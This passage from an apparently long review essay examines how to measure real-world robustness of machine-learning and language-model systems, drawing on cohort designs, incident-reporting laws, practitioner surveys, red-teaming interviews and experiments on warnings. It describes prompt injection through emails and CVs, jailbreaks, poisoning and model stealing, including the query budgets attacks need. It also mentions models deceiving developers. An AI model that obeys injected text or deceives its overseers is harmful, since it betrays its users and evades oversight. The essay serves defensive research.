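This reply doesn't show that attacks are common, and it is less convincing for attacks that cause obvious damage. A bank would eventually notice missing money, though it might never learn that a fooled model was responsible. Raff and colleagues also argue, without relying on incident counts, that attackers often have an easier option. Malware authors, for example, can hide their code with cheap packing tools instead of computing an adversarial example. The tests on cars, Gmail and phishing detectors give this view some support.

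Raff and colleagues still recommend robust methods when attackers can take the model apart on their own computers, as researchers did with the antivirus program Cylance, or when somebody has already stolen data about it. Google gave attackers much the same access when it published Magika. In a longer version of the paper, Raff and colleagues extend these exceptions to governments, banks and companies that supply models to others. They also expect adversarial attacks to eventually become the easiest way in, once companies have closed the others, and think companies should plan for robustness in the long term.

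They also suggest estimating p by having people check a random sample of the model's decisions. If reviewers found no attacks among 3,000 inputs, the true share would probably be below 0.1%. If attacks and ordinary errors were equally harmful, that would be enough to reject almost any robust model that sacrifices accuracy. But if an attack were 1,000 times as harmful as an ordinary error, a share just below 0.1% could still justify a very large loss of accuracy, so the company would need a much bigger sample. The reviewers would also have to be able to recognise attacks.

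### Why looking back could give the wrong answer

A case-control study is useful when nobody has counted every system at risk, but it needs comparison systems that would have entered the records if someone had attacked them successfully. Some AI systems that seem unharmed, and so get used for comparison, will have suffered attacks that nobody noticed.

A company that pays for robustness tests probably also pays for better monitoring, so its incident records probably miss a smaller share of attacks. Suppose that attackers compromise 5% of well-tested systems and 10% of poorly tested ones in a year, and that the owners notice 80% of the compromises in the first group and 30% in the second. The records would then show incidents at 4% of the well-tested systems and 3% of the others. Robustness testing would look slightly harmful even though attackers compromised the well-tested systems half as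 often.

Selective reporting can distort the comparison in the same way. Large companies attract more press coverage and are also more likely to have published test results. A researcher could compare only companies of similar size that use the same monitoring tools, but only a few dozen attacks have been documented across many kinds of system, so hardly any cases would be left.

### Following deployments forward

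A prospective study avoids much of this by choosing the systems before anyone knows which attackers will compromise. It is a cohort study, which follows groups with different starting scores and compares their outcomes. For email assistants like the one in the opening example, it could work as follows.

1. **Enrol deployments.** The researchers recruit several hundred organisations that use an email assistant, including ones with little security staff. They record the number of users, the tools the assistant can use and how many messages it receives from strangers.
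2. **Record laboratory scores.** An independent laboratory attacks a copy of each complete product, with its safeguards on, using the same adaptive attacks and the same number of attempts. It stores the results where the people who later judge incidents cannot see them.
3. **Define an incident.** One definition would be that text from an outsider caused the assistant to send, change or delete something without the user's approval. The researchers should record failed attempts separately.
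4. **Follow up.** Every organisation runs the same monitor for a year. The researchers also send harmless test attacks to learn what share each monitor catches. When a product changes, the laboratory tests it again, and the researchers count the following months under the new score.
5. **Compare rates.** The researchers divide incidents by the number of messages from strangers, correct for what the monitors missed, and compare deployments with low and high laboratory scores.

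Suppose that the assistants that did well in the laboratory had 12 incidents in 40 million messages, and those that did badly had 30 in 20 million. The rates are 0.3 and 1.5 per million, so the weaker group had five times as many incidents per message. If it also received four times as many attacks per message, its rate per attack would be only 1.25 times as high, and with so few incidents that difference could easily be due to chance. The laboratory scores would then have predicted which assistants had more incidents, but mostly because attackers targeted the weaker ones more often.

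An insurer setting a price needs the rate of incidents per message, whatever their cause, while a developer who wants to know whether the laboratory test measures resistance to attack needs the rate per attempt. Neither comparison shows that improving a product's score would prevent incidents, because organisations that choose robust products may differ in other ways, such as by training their staff better.

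The collections that Bieringer and colleagues compare all start from incidents or known weaknesses, so none can replace a study like this. OpenAI's forecasts come closer, but they covered one company's models and did not measure attack success. Recruiting organisations would probably be the hardest step, because they would have to let outsiders count their failures, and those that expected to do badly would be the least likely to agree.

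### Reporting duties in the EU and California

Laws that require companies to report incidents could make incident databases less dependent on volunteers and journalists. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "relevant information about serious incidents" and possible corrective measures. Bieringer and colleagues note that the accompanying Code of Practice calls for these reports to cover the affected models, root causes and fail-safe measures. They expect mandatory reporting to end the databases' reliance on media articles.

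California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. These include deaths or injuries from the theft of a model or loss of control over it, and harm from what the law calls catastrophic risks. They also include cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that makes such a catastrophe more likely.

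Both laws could supply well-documented cases of rare, severe failures, but they would miss most of what a study of adversarial robustness needs. An email assistant that sends one private document to a thief would probably fall below both thresholds. The duties described here apply to the model's developer, but the company that built the assistant or the customer using it is more likely to notice the theft. Developers don't have to report successful defences or the number of systems at risk. SB 53 also exempts individual reports from public-records requests and provides for anonymised summaries, which would make it hard to match an incident to a model's laboratory scores.

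Regulators could do that matching themselves if they also collected test results. They would still need to know how many deployments use each model, how many attacks the monitors caught, and what share of planted attacks those monitors detected.

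## Interviews and surveys of people who run machine-learning systems

People who build and run machine-learning systems can tell researchers in confidence about attacks that were never made public, which incident databases miss. Researchers can also ask them what access outsiders have to their systems, which helps to show whether a laboratory threat model is realistic.

### What companies feared in 2020

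In an early study from Microsoft, *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed the developer in charge of the models and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, ten worked in cybersecurity, and none was a startup.

Kumar and colleagues asked each organisation which single attack would hurt it most. Ten chose poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from. Six chose model stealing, in which an attacker copies a model by sending it queries and recording the answers. Only two chose adversarial examples. The researchers suggest that poisoning worried people because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post offensive messages. If so, the ranking reflects one famous incident more than the likelihood of each attack.

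Few organisations were prepared for any of these attacks. Five had working knowledge of the subject, and six were ready to assign staff to it. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools. Many security analysts assumed that popular software for building models, such as Google's TensorFlow, already resisted attacks.

The published figures contain small errors. The answers about the worst attack add up to 29, although each of the 28 organisations could choose only one, and the introduction gives the number without tools as 25 of 28. Neither error changes the overall findings, but they are now dated because the interviews took place before companies began to build products on chatbots. The interviews also covered fears and preparations, so they don't show how often attacks happen.

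### Attacks that practitioners remembered

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether they had ever experienced a "circumvention" of their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, and the researchers asked them to describe it. Nine of the replies were blank or too vague to classify, six described data breaches, and four described ordinary security problems such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

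That left five attacks on machine learning, or 3.6% of the sample. One involved job seekers who spammed a recruitment system. Two involved self-driving vehicles that misread images, though the people who reported them doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The other two were poisoning attacks. In one, workers labelling training data at a partner company feared that automation would replace them and stalled or sabotaged the work, which they could do without any knowledge of the model.

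Grosse and colleagues describe their figure as the first published estimate of real attacks that the media had not covered. The estimate is very rough. Even if the sample had been random, five cases in 139 would be compatible with a true share from about 1% to 8%. Without the two doubtful cases, the estimate falls to 2.2%.

The sample wasn't random either. The researchers recruited unpaid participants through their own contacts and online communities for machine-learning practitioners. Thirty-five participants were academics with no industry experience; excluding them would raise the share to at most 4.8%. The result can't be converted into attacks per system per year, because the question didn't specify a time period and counted people instead of attacks. Eight of the 24 had seen more than four circumventions.

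The researchers asked participants how relevant various attacks were and included one they had made up, in which training data deletes a model that has not been trained yet. Some participants rated it a serious concern, but on the whole it was rated well below the real attacks. This makes the other answers more credible, because most participants were evidently doing more than agreeing that everything sounded dangerous.

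Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals, five of whom had come across security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects. This result can't be compared with the much lower figure of 3.6%, because a vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker may never have used. The researchers found some of the 12 through posters at a 2023 conference, so parts of the paper, published in February 2026, may describe experience from several years earlier.

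Kakkad and colleagues also report that professionals with a background in security or privacy worried more about attacks on models, while a machine-learning background made no clear difference. They ran six statistical tests on those 12 people. Three were significant, but only one would remain significant after the usual correction for running several tests. For the academic side, they had 15 students try two hacking puzzles, one of which involved poisoning a chatbot's training data. Afterwards, more students saw a connection between machine learning and security. The two groups did different tasks and answered different questions, so the study can't measure how far industry and academia disagree.

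### Models that nobody watches

People can't report attacks they didn't notice, and most of the practitioners in one interview study had no means of noticing them. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers about why companies don't defend their models. Nearly half had never heard of attacks on machine learning. One had implemented a defence, and one had tested models for vulnerability to such attacks before release. None monitored models for attacks once they were in use.

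Some respondents monitored accuracy or waited for customers to complain. These methods might reveal a poisoned model that had become worse at everything, but they would probably miss an adversarial example, which causes one wrong answer and leaves the rest unchanged.

The interviews suggest several reasons for the lack of defences:

- **No requirement.** Clients, managers and training courses rarely asked for protection against these attacks.
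- **No owner.** Modellers often assumed that the security team would handle the problem, but many had little contact with that team.
- **Cost.** A participant who worked for a defence contractor said that a company would need three or four very expensive specialists.
- **Accuracy.** Some defences make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs, and one participant said that a bank would refuse to accept this because errors lose it money.
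- **No ready-made tools.** Participants wanted defences built into the software they already used, and found research papers hard to turn into working code.

Mink and colleagues recruited through Upwork, a website for freelancers, and paid $89 per interview. Their advertisement did not mention security, which was a good choice because mentioning it would have attracted more people who already cared about it. But freelancers aged 23 to 37 may differ from the staff of a large bank or technology company. The researchers wanted a varied sample that would reveal the obstacles. They did not try to measure how common each obstacle is, so their finding of one defended model among 21 practitioners is not an estimate for the whole industry.

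Some of these models may not have needed a defence. At least five participants built sales, financial or economic forecasting models, and outsiders may have had no way to send them inputs. Raff and colleagues' argument that most organisations can manage without robust models would apply well to such cases. Mink and colleagues treat missing defences as a problem, but whether a particular model needs one depends on who can send it inputs.

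The 3.6% figure could be far too low given the lack of monitoring, because surveys, like incident databases, miss attacks that victims don't notice. Assuming nobody reported an attack by mistake, the true share would be about 7% if half of the victims noticed and 36% if one in ten did.

Asking practitioners how many attacks they miss does not produce useful estimates. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked practitioners to rate from 1 to 100 how likely they were to notice an attack. The answers averaged about 50, with a quarter below about 25 and a quarter above about 75. Picking numbers at random would give much the same result, and the researchers left the question out of their analysis.

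### Comparing research assumptions with real access

In their 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues mainly aimed to compare the access that research attacks assume with the access that real systems give. Practitioners know much more about the access their systems give than about hidden attacks. The researchers recruited 271 people through social media, LinkedIn messages and online communities between April and July 2023. The anonymous questionnaire had 43 questions, and 201 people answered all of them. Participants with several projects chose one, such as their favourite.

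About a third (32.8%) said outsiders could send their model inputs and see the outputs. A quarter (25.1%) gave outsiders no access to the data, the model or its outputs. Only 4.1% gave outsiders both the model and a way to submit inputs, which a white-box attack requires. Gmail's file-type model was similarly exposed because Google had published it.

Black-box attacks depend on how many queries an outsider can make. Grosse and colleagues used two earlier reviews to find how many queries published attacks need, and compared those numbers with the limits that practitioners reported.

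| Queries | Black-box attacks using adversarial examples that need this many | Model-stealing attacks that need this many | Real systems with this limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 36.5% |
| Under 100 | 2 | 5 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 9 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 16 | 7.4% |
| Over 100,000 | 0 | 10 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | – | – | 15.6% |
| No answer | – | – | 19.1% |

Eight of the 11 attacks using adversarial examples need between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of the systems have a query limit in that range. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers have focused on an uncommon case and that threat models often overstate what an attacker can do.

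This comparison makes the attacks look less practical than they are. An attack that needs 1,000 queries also works within the limits of every system that allows more:

systems within reach of a 1,000-query attack = 7.4% + 1.1% + 15.6% = 24.1%

An attacker who needed only 100 queries could also reach the systems in the 4.8% row, for a total of 28.9%. Cutting the number of queries tenfold would therefore add fewer than five percentage points. An attack that needed a handful of queries could reach up to 44.4%. The most demanding model-stealing attacks, which need more than 100,000 queries, could reach at most 16.7%.

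All these percentages include the people who skipped the question. Among those who answered, the 24.1% becomes 29.8%.

Some of the 36.5% in the row for no queries may allow a few, because the lowest option in the published questionnaire was "<10", with no separate option for zero. That matters for attacks built on a substitute model, which may need only one attempt against the real target. The altered stop signs that fooled one of the cars on sale required no earlier queries to that car. The question also concerned a single outsider, so an attacker with ten accounts might get ten times the limit.

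The assumptions about poisoning were further from practice. In 13 of the 16 poisoning papers in another review, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, and in the other three more than 30%. Only 6.6% of practitioners said that outsiders could access their training data directly. Others took some of their training data from public sources such as the internet, usually either a very small share or a large one.

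Grosse and colleagues use the share of public data to estimate how much an attacker could alter. That share is an upper limit. A company might take 80% of its data from the web, but someone who edits a few web pages controls a tiny part of that 80%. Attacks that need to alter less than 1% of the data are therefore probably more realistic than the survey's comparison implies, and attacks that need to alter 20% are probably less realistic.

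The sample leaned towards Europe and North America. The researchers put its margin of error at about 6%, but that calculation assumes random sampling. They excluded people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT. The results therefore describe models that companies built or adapted themselves in 2023, often with fewer than 1,000 input values, and are of little use for understanding prompt injection or jailbreaks.

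Practitioners can also be wrong about what access an attack requires. One contractor whom Mink and colleagues interviewed offered a model through a public interface but believed that an attacker would have to break into the company's internal systems to use adversarial examples. Anyone who could query the interface could have tried a black-box attack. In a survey, this contractor might have correctly reported public access but rated the attack as impossible, so questions about what access outsiders have are more reliable than questions about risk.

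The survey helps to estimate exposure, but even perfect answers about access would not give an attack success rate, which has to be measured by attacking the product. If a 1,000-query attack fools 90% of models in the laboratory, multiplying 90% by 24.1% does not establish that 21.7% of real systems are vulnerable. Some of those systems will have other layers that block the attack, as Facebook's spam defences do, and some may be easier to fool than the laboratory models.

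### Teams that run language-model agents

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that run language-model agents and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. They based their main results on the interviews and the 86 survey responses about agents that were in use or in a pilot.

Many of these agents worked under close supervision. In the survey, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% of teams relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. Employees were the main users of 52% of the agents, and outside customers were the main users of 40%. Several teams said they had started with employees because mistakes would do less harm and more people would be available to check the agent's work. Teams dealt with security mostly by restricting what the agent could do.

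A laboratory test that gives an agent many tools and no supervisor may therefore overstate the danger to a typical agent of 2025. But these restrictions stop fewer attacks than they seem to. An agent that only employees use may still read emails from customers, any of which could contain a prompt injection. A limit of ten steps doesn't help if the agent can forward a private document in one. Supervision helps more if a person sees the harmful step before it happens.

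Seventeen of the 20 teams used closed models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which rules out most white-box attacks by outsiders. Attackers can still test attacks on the same model, but they would have to guess the agent's instructions and tools.

Some teams kept old models running because a new one would have disrupted the agent's work, much as Evtimov and colleagues had found with earlier systems. A robustness score for a company's newest model may therefore be a poor guide to the agent a customer is using. Three quarters of the teams used no formal benchmarks and relied on expert feedback or on comparing versions in trials with real users. These methods are good at finding an agent that annoys its users, but would reveal a weakness to prompt injection only if someone happened to attack during the trial.

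Pan and colleagues recruited many participants through their professional networks and through events and courses linked to the University of California, Berkeley. Every survey question was optional, so some percentages are based on fewer than 70 agents. The researchers advise against treating the numbers as fixed rates. Agents can also work for much longer than they could in 2025, so teams may now let them take more steps unsupervised.

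Future interviews could establish more precisely where an attacker's text can enter a system. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of staff who monitor companies for cyberattacks, participants drew flowcharts of their work and marked the tasks in which a language model helped. Researchers could ask a team to also mark every point where the model reads something an outsider wrote and every action it can take before a person reviews it. A laboratory could then build its threat model from the chart instead of guessing.

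### How red teamers choose what to test

In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who had created or reused collections of prompts for attacking language models. Nineteen of them worked on single-message attacks. Real users can keep rephrasing a request over a long conversation, and a test built from single messages can't measure how often that works.

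Twenty of the 22 participants thought of red teaming as a search through a huge space of possible prompts. They judged their work mainly by attack success rate, how much of the space they covered and how varied the prompts were. None of these measures requires knowing which attacks people use against products. A few participants started from real behaviour. One had read Reddit posts in which users shared ChatGPT's detailed answers about robbery, and another had collected forum discussions about how to "tame" a chatbot. Using such posts is a simple way to bring a laboratory test closer to deployment, although it captures only methods that users choose to publish.

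The researchers ranked potential participants by how often others had downloaded or cited their work, so they probably reached people whose prompts are widely used. But they reached few companies, since only 16 of the 76 people they invited worked in industry, and three of those agreed to take part. Fifteen of the 22 participants were PhD students. The focus on single messages may therefore be less common inside companies, which have their own private tests.

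*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) describes red teaming inside organisations, based on 15 formal interviews in China. Five participants were university researchers, and six worked on AI risks inside technology companies. More than half of the participants had been red teaming for less than a year. Testing often came just before release, when the product was already finished, and testers seldom used research on who the users were or what might harm them. One company was a partial exception, because it recruited unusually aggressive users to attack its product alongside the professionals.

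Eleven of the 15 wanted automated tools but did not rely on the available ones, which they found poorly suited to their needs. Published attack success rates often come from automated attacks, so they may reflect a different kind of testing from what these companies did before release. The study was published in November 2025, and the tools have probably improved since the interviews.

Managers can also influence the result. One tester described making a system generate false reports of weather disasters. The managers at first thought the material might attract attention on social media, but later angrily ordered the team to stop attacking because, the tester said, "They want the blue team to win." (The blue team defends the system.) This is one person's account, and Ren and colleagues could not observe the work itself. But a company that stops a test early may report few successful attacks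 for a reason unrelated to the model. Readers who want to use such a result need to know how long the testers worked, what they were allowed to try and who decided when to stop.

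## How readers use robustness reports

Once a red team's results leave the company, they affect a deployment only if someone reads them and makes a different decision as a result. There is little research on how often that happens. The closest direct evidence comes from interviews about benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models and often quote in their marketing.

### How practitioners used benchmark scores

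For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. They included PhD students, a nurse, a chief technology officer and a venture capitalist. All 19 had either used benchmarks at work or decided against using them.

Bad scores influenced decisions more than good ones. A drop from an earlier version could prompt engineers to look for a mistake, and one participant called a very poor score a "hammer blow" that could end a project. Outside academia, a good score rarely settled a decision. A software developer had seen people make small code changes because of a benchmark, but had never seen one determine whether a product launched.

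Participants could tell from the scores which of two models did better, but not whether the better one was good enough. One engineer gave the example of a legal benchmark on which every model scores between 70% and 80%. Those scores could be very good if people score 60%, or inadequate if the work requires 99%. Many participants therefore built tests around their own task or had people try the model by hand. One company chose not to use automated tests because improvements to its models could be too subtle for such tests to detect.

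Benchmarks still influenced some decisions. *More than Marketing?* labelled 10 interview passages as describing a decision based directly on a benchmark result, 14 as describing one that a result influenced, and 2 as describing one that a result did not influence. These counts combine research with product and policy work, and one participant could supply several passages. Participants may also have wanted to appear careful, as the paper acknowledges. The interviews concerned benchmarks in general, so they are only indirect evidence about robustness results.

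If readers treat robustness results the same way, they will reject a model with a high attack success rate and do more testing on a model with a low one. This is mostly sensible, since a low rate may only reflect a weak attacker. But rejecting the model with the higher rate makes sense only if the two rates measure the same thing.

### When two attack success rates are comparable

Jailbreak studies use "attack success rate" for several different quantities and then compare them. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to calling a new drug better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one.

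One difference is the number of attempts, as in the opening example of the email assistant. An attack that succeeds on 1% of tries has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A buyer who saw the two figures in separate reports might think they described different products and choose the one with 1%, although it is no safer.

Readers can convert one figure into the other only if they know how the successes are spread across the attacker's goals. The average success rate per try is 1% in every row of this table.

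| Chance of success per try | Goals reached at least once in 100 tries |
|---|---|
| 1% for every goal | 63% |
| 2% for half the goals, zero for the rest | 43% |
| 100% for one goal in 100, zero for the rest | 1% |

Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect in two versions of Llama 2. They submitted each of 100 harmful requests 49 times at each of 49 settings. The average success rate per try stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once rose as the answers became more random. This happened because more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none, and repeated tries made at least one success likely.

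The goals may also differ. The jailbreak study with mostly borderline political prompts counted a request for tips on using adult dating apps as harmful, so a model that answers it looks less safe than one that refuses.

Even with the same goals and the same number of attempts, the judge can create a difference between two systems' measured attack success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of all attacks succeed on each system and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet the measured rates average 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge catches 76% of real successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures on the first system, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% on the second. Real judges' errors also vary by model. The researchers who developed one jailbreak method noticed that their judges often marked safe replies from Claude 2.1 as harmful, a mistake the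 judges rarely made with other models. Few jailbreak studies report the judge's accuracy for each model separately.

A low attack success rate can also hide frequent refusals of ordinary requests. Anthropic's prototype classifiers withstood thousands of hours of attack but refused 44% of ordinary traffic. One participant in Hardy and colleagues' study, who builds safety tests, rarely reports a single number because one measure often improves while another gets worse.

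### A review of 100 commercial agents

Buyers who don't trust developers' figures can look for an outside review. *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, June 2026) scored 100 agents of ten types, including coding tools and customer-service agents, and reported that 83% of claimed defences "are not publicly verifiable".

Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* describes a method that scores agents from public documents without attacking them, so the 83% figure doesn't mean that 83% of the defences failed a test. An automated pipeline of AI models gathers the documents and scores each agent's default settings, and people review the results it flags. Each agent gets up to three points for each of five kinds of defence. Three points require public evidence, such as published research or code that anyone can inspect. A defence that only the vendor has documented can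 earn at most two, and one that the reviewers infer from the agent's design can earn one.

Neelou, who led the project, told the news site Help Net Security that independent verification means "evidence from public sources, as opposed to confidential vendor docs". A defence that an outside laboratory tested thoroughly would therefore still count as unverified if the results were confidential. The other 17% of defences, which count as verified, include some that nobody attacked, because compliance certificates can count as public evidence. Neelou and colleagues found almost no correlation between a vendor's certificates and its agent's defences, except for monitoring.

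Some of the other findings partly reflect the scoring rules. Neelou and colleagues report that whether an agent can execute tools explains 76% of the variation in potential damage. But the ability to run code makes up 20% of the damage score, and access to files and networks another 35%. They also report that sandboxing, which confines an agent to a restricted environment, cuts remaining risk by a factor of about 2.6. They ran no attacks, so this figure can't be a measured fall in successful attacks.

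The overall score is easy to misread. It combines attack surface (A), potential damage (B) and defences (D):

score = B × (A × D ÷ 7 + 5) ÷ (A + 5)

When an agent has seven defence points, its score equals its potential damage, B. Two such agents with the same attack surface and potential damage of 7 and 3 would therefore score 7 and 3, which Adversa AI recommends reading as "minimal risk" and "high risk" respectively. The agent that can do more damage gets the safer label. The score is meant to show how much capability an organisation can reasonably adopt, but a buyer looking for the least dangerous agent could easily choose the wrong one.

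Help Net Security's headline, *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar*, understates how many agents met the review's bar for defence. The 11% includes only agents with both strong defences and a large attack surface. Another 33% met the same defence threshold with a smaller attack surface, so 44% met it in total.

The review led by the security company Adversa AI is a useful guide to what vendors publish. It also gives buyers good advice to ask for red-team results showing that a control blocks attacks. Adversa AI calls the review independent in its press release, *AIRQ* (2026), but a security company has a commercial interest in the subject.

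### Experiments on model cards and warnings

A brief search in December 2026 found no experiment that gave people robustness results and measured what they understood or chose. The closest experiments are about warnings to chatbot users and about documents such as model cards, in which developers describe a model's training, uses and limitations.

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) tested whether model cards affect downloads from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. One researcher wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The team compared these models' downloads in the three weeks before and after adding the cards with those of 92 similar models. In the first batch of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% in the comparison group. In the second batch of 16, they rose by 29%, with no clear change in the comparison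 group.

The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but the three weeks after the second batch included the same holiday. Downloads also don't show whether anyone read or understood the cards. One interviewee in *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) wondered how many people would read a whole card in advance when they were busy at work. Readers would have learned little about robustness from most cards anyway, because only 15% of the 32,111 cards that Liang and colleagues analysed had a section on evaluation.

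In another experiment, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025, *Impact Assessment Card*) gave 235 people either a short card or a full report on the risks and benefits of a proposed AI system, then asked them to write an email supporting or opposing it. The participants included developers, compliance experts and members of the public. Those with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. The paper also cites a study in which non-experts found short model cards easier to understand than long ones but trusted the AI slightly less after reading them. A good email can still recommend the wrong system, so neither result shows that short documents lead to better choices.

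Trust and good judgement can also change separately. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 500 people to see either a standard one-line disclaimer or one of four sets of cards explaining the risks of using chatbots for health information. Average trust on a five-point scale was 3.13 with the disclaimer and 2.73 with the cards. The cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on a chatbot (3.85, versus 3.97 with the disclaimer, a difference that could easily be chance). The experiment did not test whether people's decisions were right, so we can't tell from it whether the lower trust was an improvement.

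*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes a similar gap in an experiment where 2,610 people each discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter and agree with them. The two more explicit warnings slightly reduced trust in the chatbot but had little effect on how much its advice influenced people. A buyer might likewise think less of a product after reading a worrying robustness report but still deploy it in the same way.

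Certificates are simpler than cards, but their effects are mixed. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites one study in which labels increased trust in AI and another that found no evidence of an increase. People may also overestimate how much certificates affect them. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites survey data in which about 71% of investors who had used automated investment services said certification was very important when looking for a financial adviser.

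### A feasible experiment

An experiment on robustness reports could use the email assistant from the earlier examples. All participants would be people who choose or build AI products, and all would read about the same assistant, in which each message has a 1% chance of stealing a given document. Chance would decide which of three accurate reports each person sees:

- **One try.** An attack succeeds 1% of the time.
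- **Many tries.** An attacker who sends 100 messages gets the document 63% of the time.
- **Full account.** The report gives both figures and explains who attacked, what counted as success and how often the judge was wrong.

The researchers would first test readers' comprehension with questions that have correct answers. They could ask how likely an attacker who sends 100 messages is to get a document, or whether the result covers attackers who adapt to the assistant's defences.

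Participants would then choose between this assistant and a rival. Half would see a safer rival, with a reported attack success rate of 30% over 100 messages, and half would see a more dangerous one, with a rate of 90%. Someone who had seen only the 1% figure might keep the first assistant in both cases. The study needs both rivals because, with only the safer one, a frightening report could seem to improve judgement just by making everyone reject the first assistant.

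Finally, participants would divide a fixed budget among safeguards, such as requiring the owner's approval before the assistant forwards a document, limiting messages from strangers, or paying for another test. Another test should be one of the options because many of the people Hardy and colleagues interviewed relied on their own tests.

The researchers would need about 170 people per group, or 510 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct answers from 40% to 55%. That is close to the size of Zhou and colleagues' experiment, although people who choose AI products at work would be harder to recruit than members of the public. A developer could also run a version of the experiment by showing real customers different reports and recording which safeguards they turn on.

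Readers can understand a robustness report perfectly and still not know whether the reported rate holds in production. From the published results for hidden traffic signs, they would have expected about half of the 30 combinations of attack, car and sign to work, but only two did. They would also have underestimated how often attacks succeed against jailbreak and prompt-injection defences, because the reported rates were near zero until attackers adapted.

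A clear report can do more harm than a confusing one if its number is wrong. A buyer who doesn't understand the 1% figure might require the owner's approval as a precaution, while one who understands and believes it might decide that approval isn't worth the trouble. If the true rate in production were 10% per message, an attacker who sent 100 independent messages would almost certainly get the document. The experiment could show that the second buyer dropped the safeguard, but researchers would have to attack the deployed assistant or examine its logs to find out whether that was a mistake.

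## Randomised trials of defences

A randomised trial lets chance decide who gets a defence. Any other difference between the groups is then also due to chance, and tends to shrink as the groups grow. A company that sells the email assistant could instead compare customers who require the owner's approval before the assistant forwards a document with customers who don't, but these groups may also differ in other ways, as in a cohort study.

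Technology companies routinely run randomised trials, which they call A/B tests, on new features. A brief search in December 2026 found no published A/B test of a jailbreak or prompt-injection defence in a live product, though companies may well run them privately. The best evidence that a large trial of a defence is possible comes from a hospital group that tested its staff.

### Phishing training at UC San Diego Health

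Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed an eight-month trial with 19,789 employees. UC San Diego Health sent each of them a fake phishing email about once a month in 2023. The employees were randomly assigned to five groups of roughly 3,950. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link saw a page of advice on spotting phishing, and each group had a different version. In the fifth group, anyone who clicked saw an ordinary error page.

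The trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often, averaging about 12.0% against 13.8% over the ten emails. The choice of email affected clicks far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about holiday policy. If the hospital had trained everybody, sent the holiday email first and finished with the password email, clicks would have fallen from 31% to 2% and the training would have seemed very effective.

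Some earlier workplace studies made this kind of before-and-after comparison without an untrained group, and reported that training worked. Most laboratory studies, which used role-play and quizzes, also found a benefit. But in *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a 15-month experiment by Lain and colleagues with 14,000 employees of another organisation, trained staff clicked more often than untrained staff. Training did have a small effect in the newer trial, so the title of UC San Diego's press release, *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, slightly overstates the result.

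The effect was so small because only people who clicked saw any training, about 10% of staff in a typical exercise, and more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. The 1.7 points therefore measure the effect of running the programme with busy staff, which an employer needs to know before paying for it, rather than the effect of reading the advice carefully.

Employees who completed the interactive lessons were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but completion was not randomised. Conscientious people may finish more lessons and also click less, and Ho and colleagues accept that this could explain the result.

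The attacks were fake, and the hospital configured its email system to let them through. The trial therefore measures only how people respond to phishing emails that have already passed the filters, and a click is just one step towards a break-in. In two of the months, a settings error caused Microsoft's filter to quarantine nearly all the test emails for part of the untrained group. The researchers noticed and excluded the affected data, which would otherwise have made the untrained group seem unusually good at resisting phishing.

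### Warnings and monitors for AI agents

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings on 303 people who worked with AI agents that an attacker had manipulated. In one task, participants chose the best job candidate with help from an agent that had read a hidden instruction in a CV. Each person did three of nine such tasks with one of three warnings, assigned at random.

| Warning | Noticed something odd, or were unsure |
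|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every reply | 20.0% |
| A pop-up when the agent's output looked suspicious | 25.0% |

Far fewer could say what the attack was: 2.7% with the single notice and 17.2% with the pop-up.

The experiment had no group without a warning, so it can compare the warnings with each other but can't show that any of them is better than no warning. It also had no tasks with an honest agent, so a pop-up that makes people suspicious of everything would score well, even though it would be a nuisance in a product. Some participants may have counted the pop-up itself as something odd.

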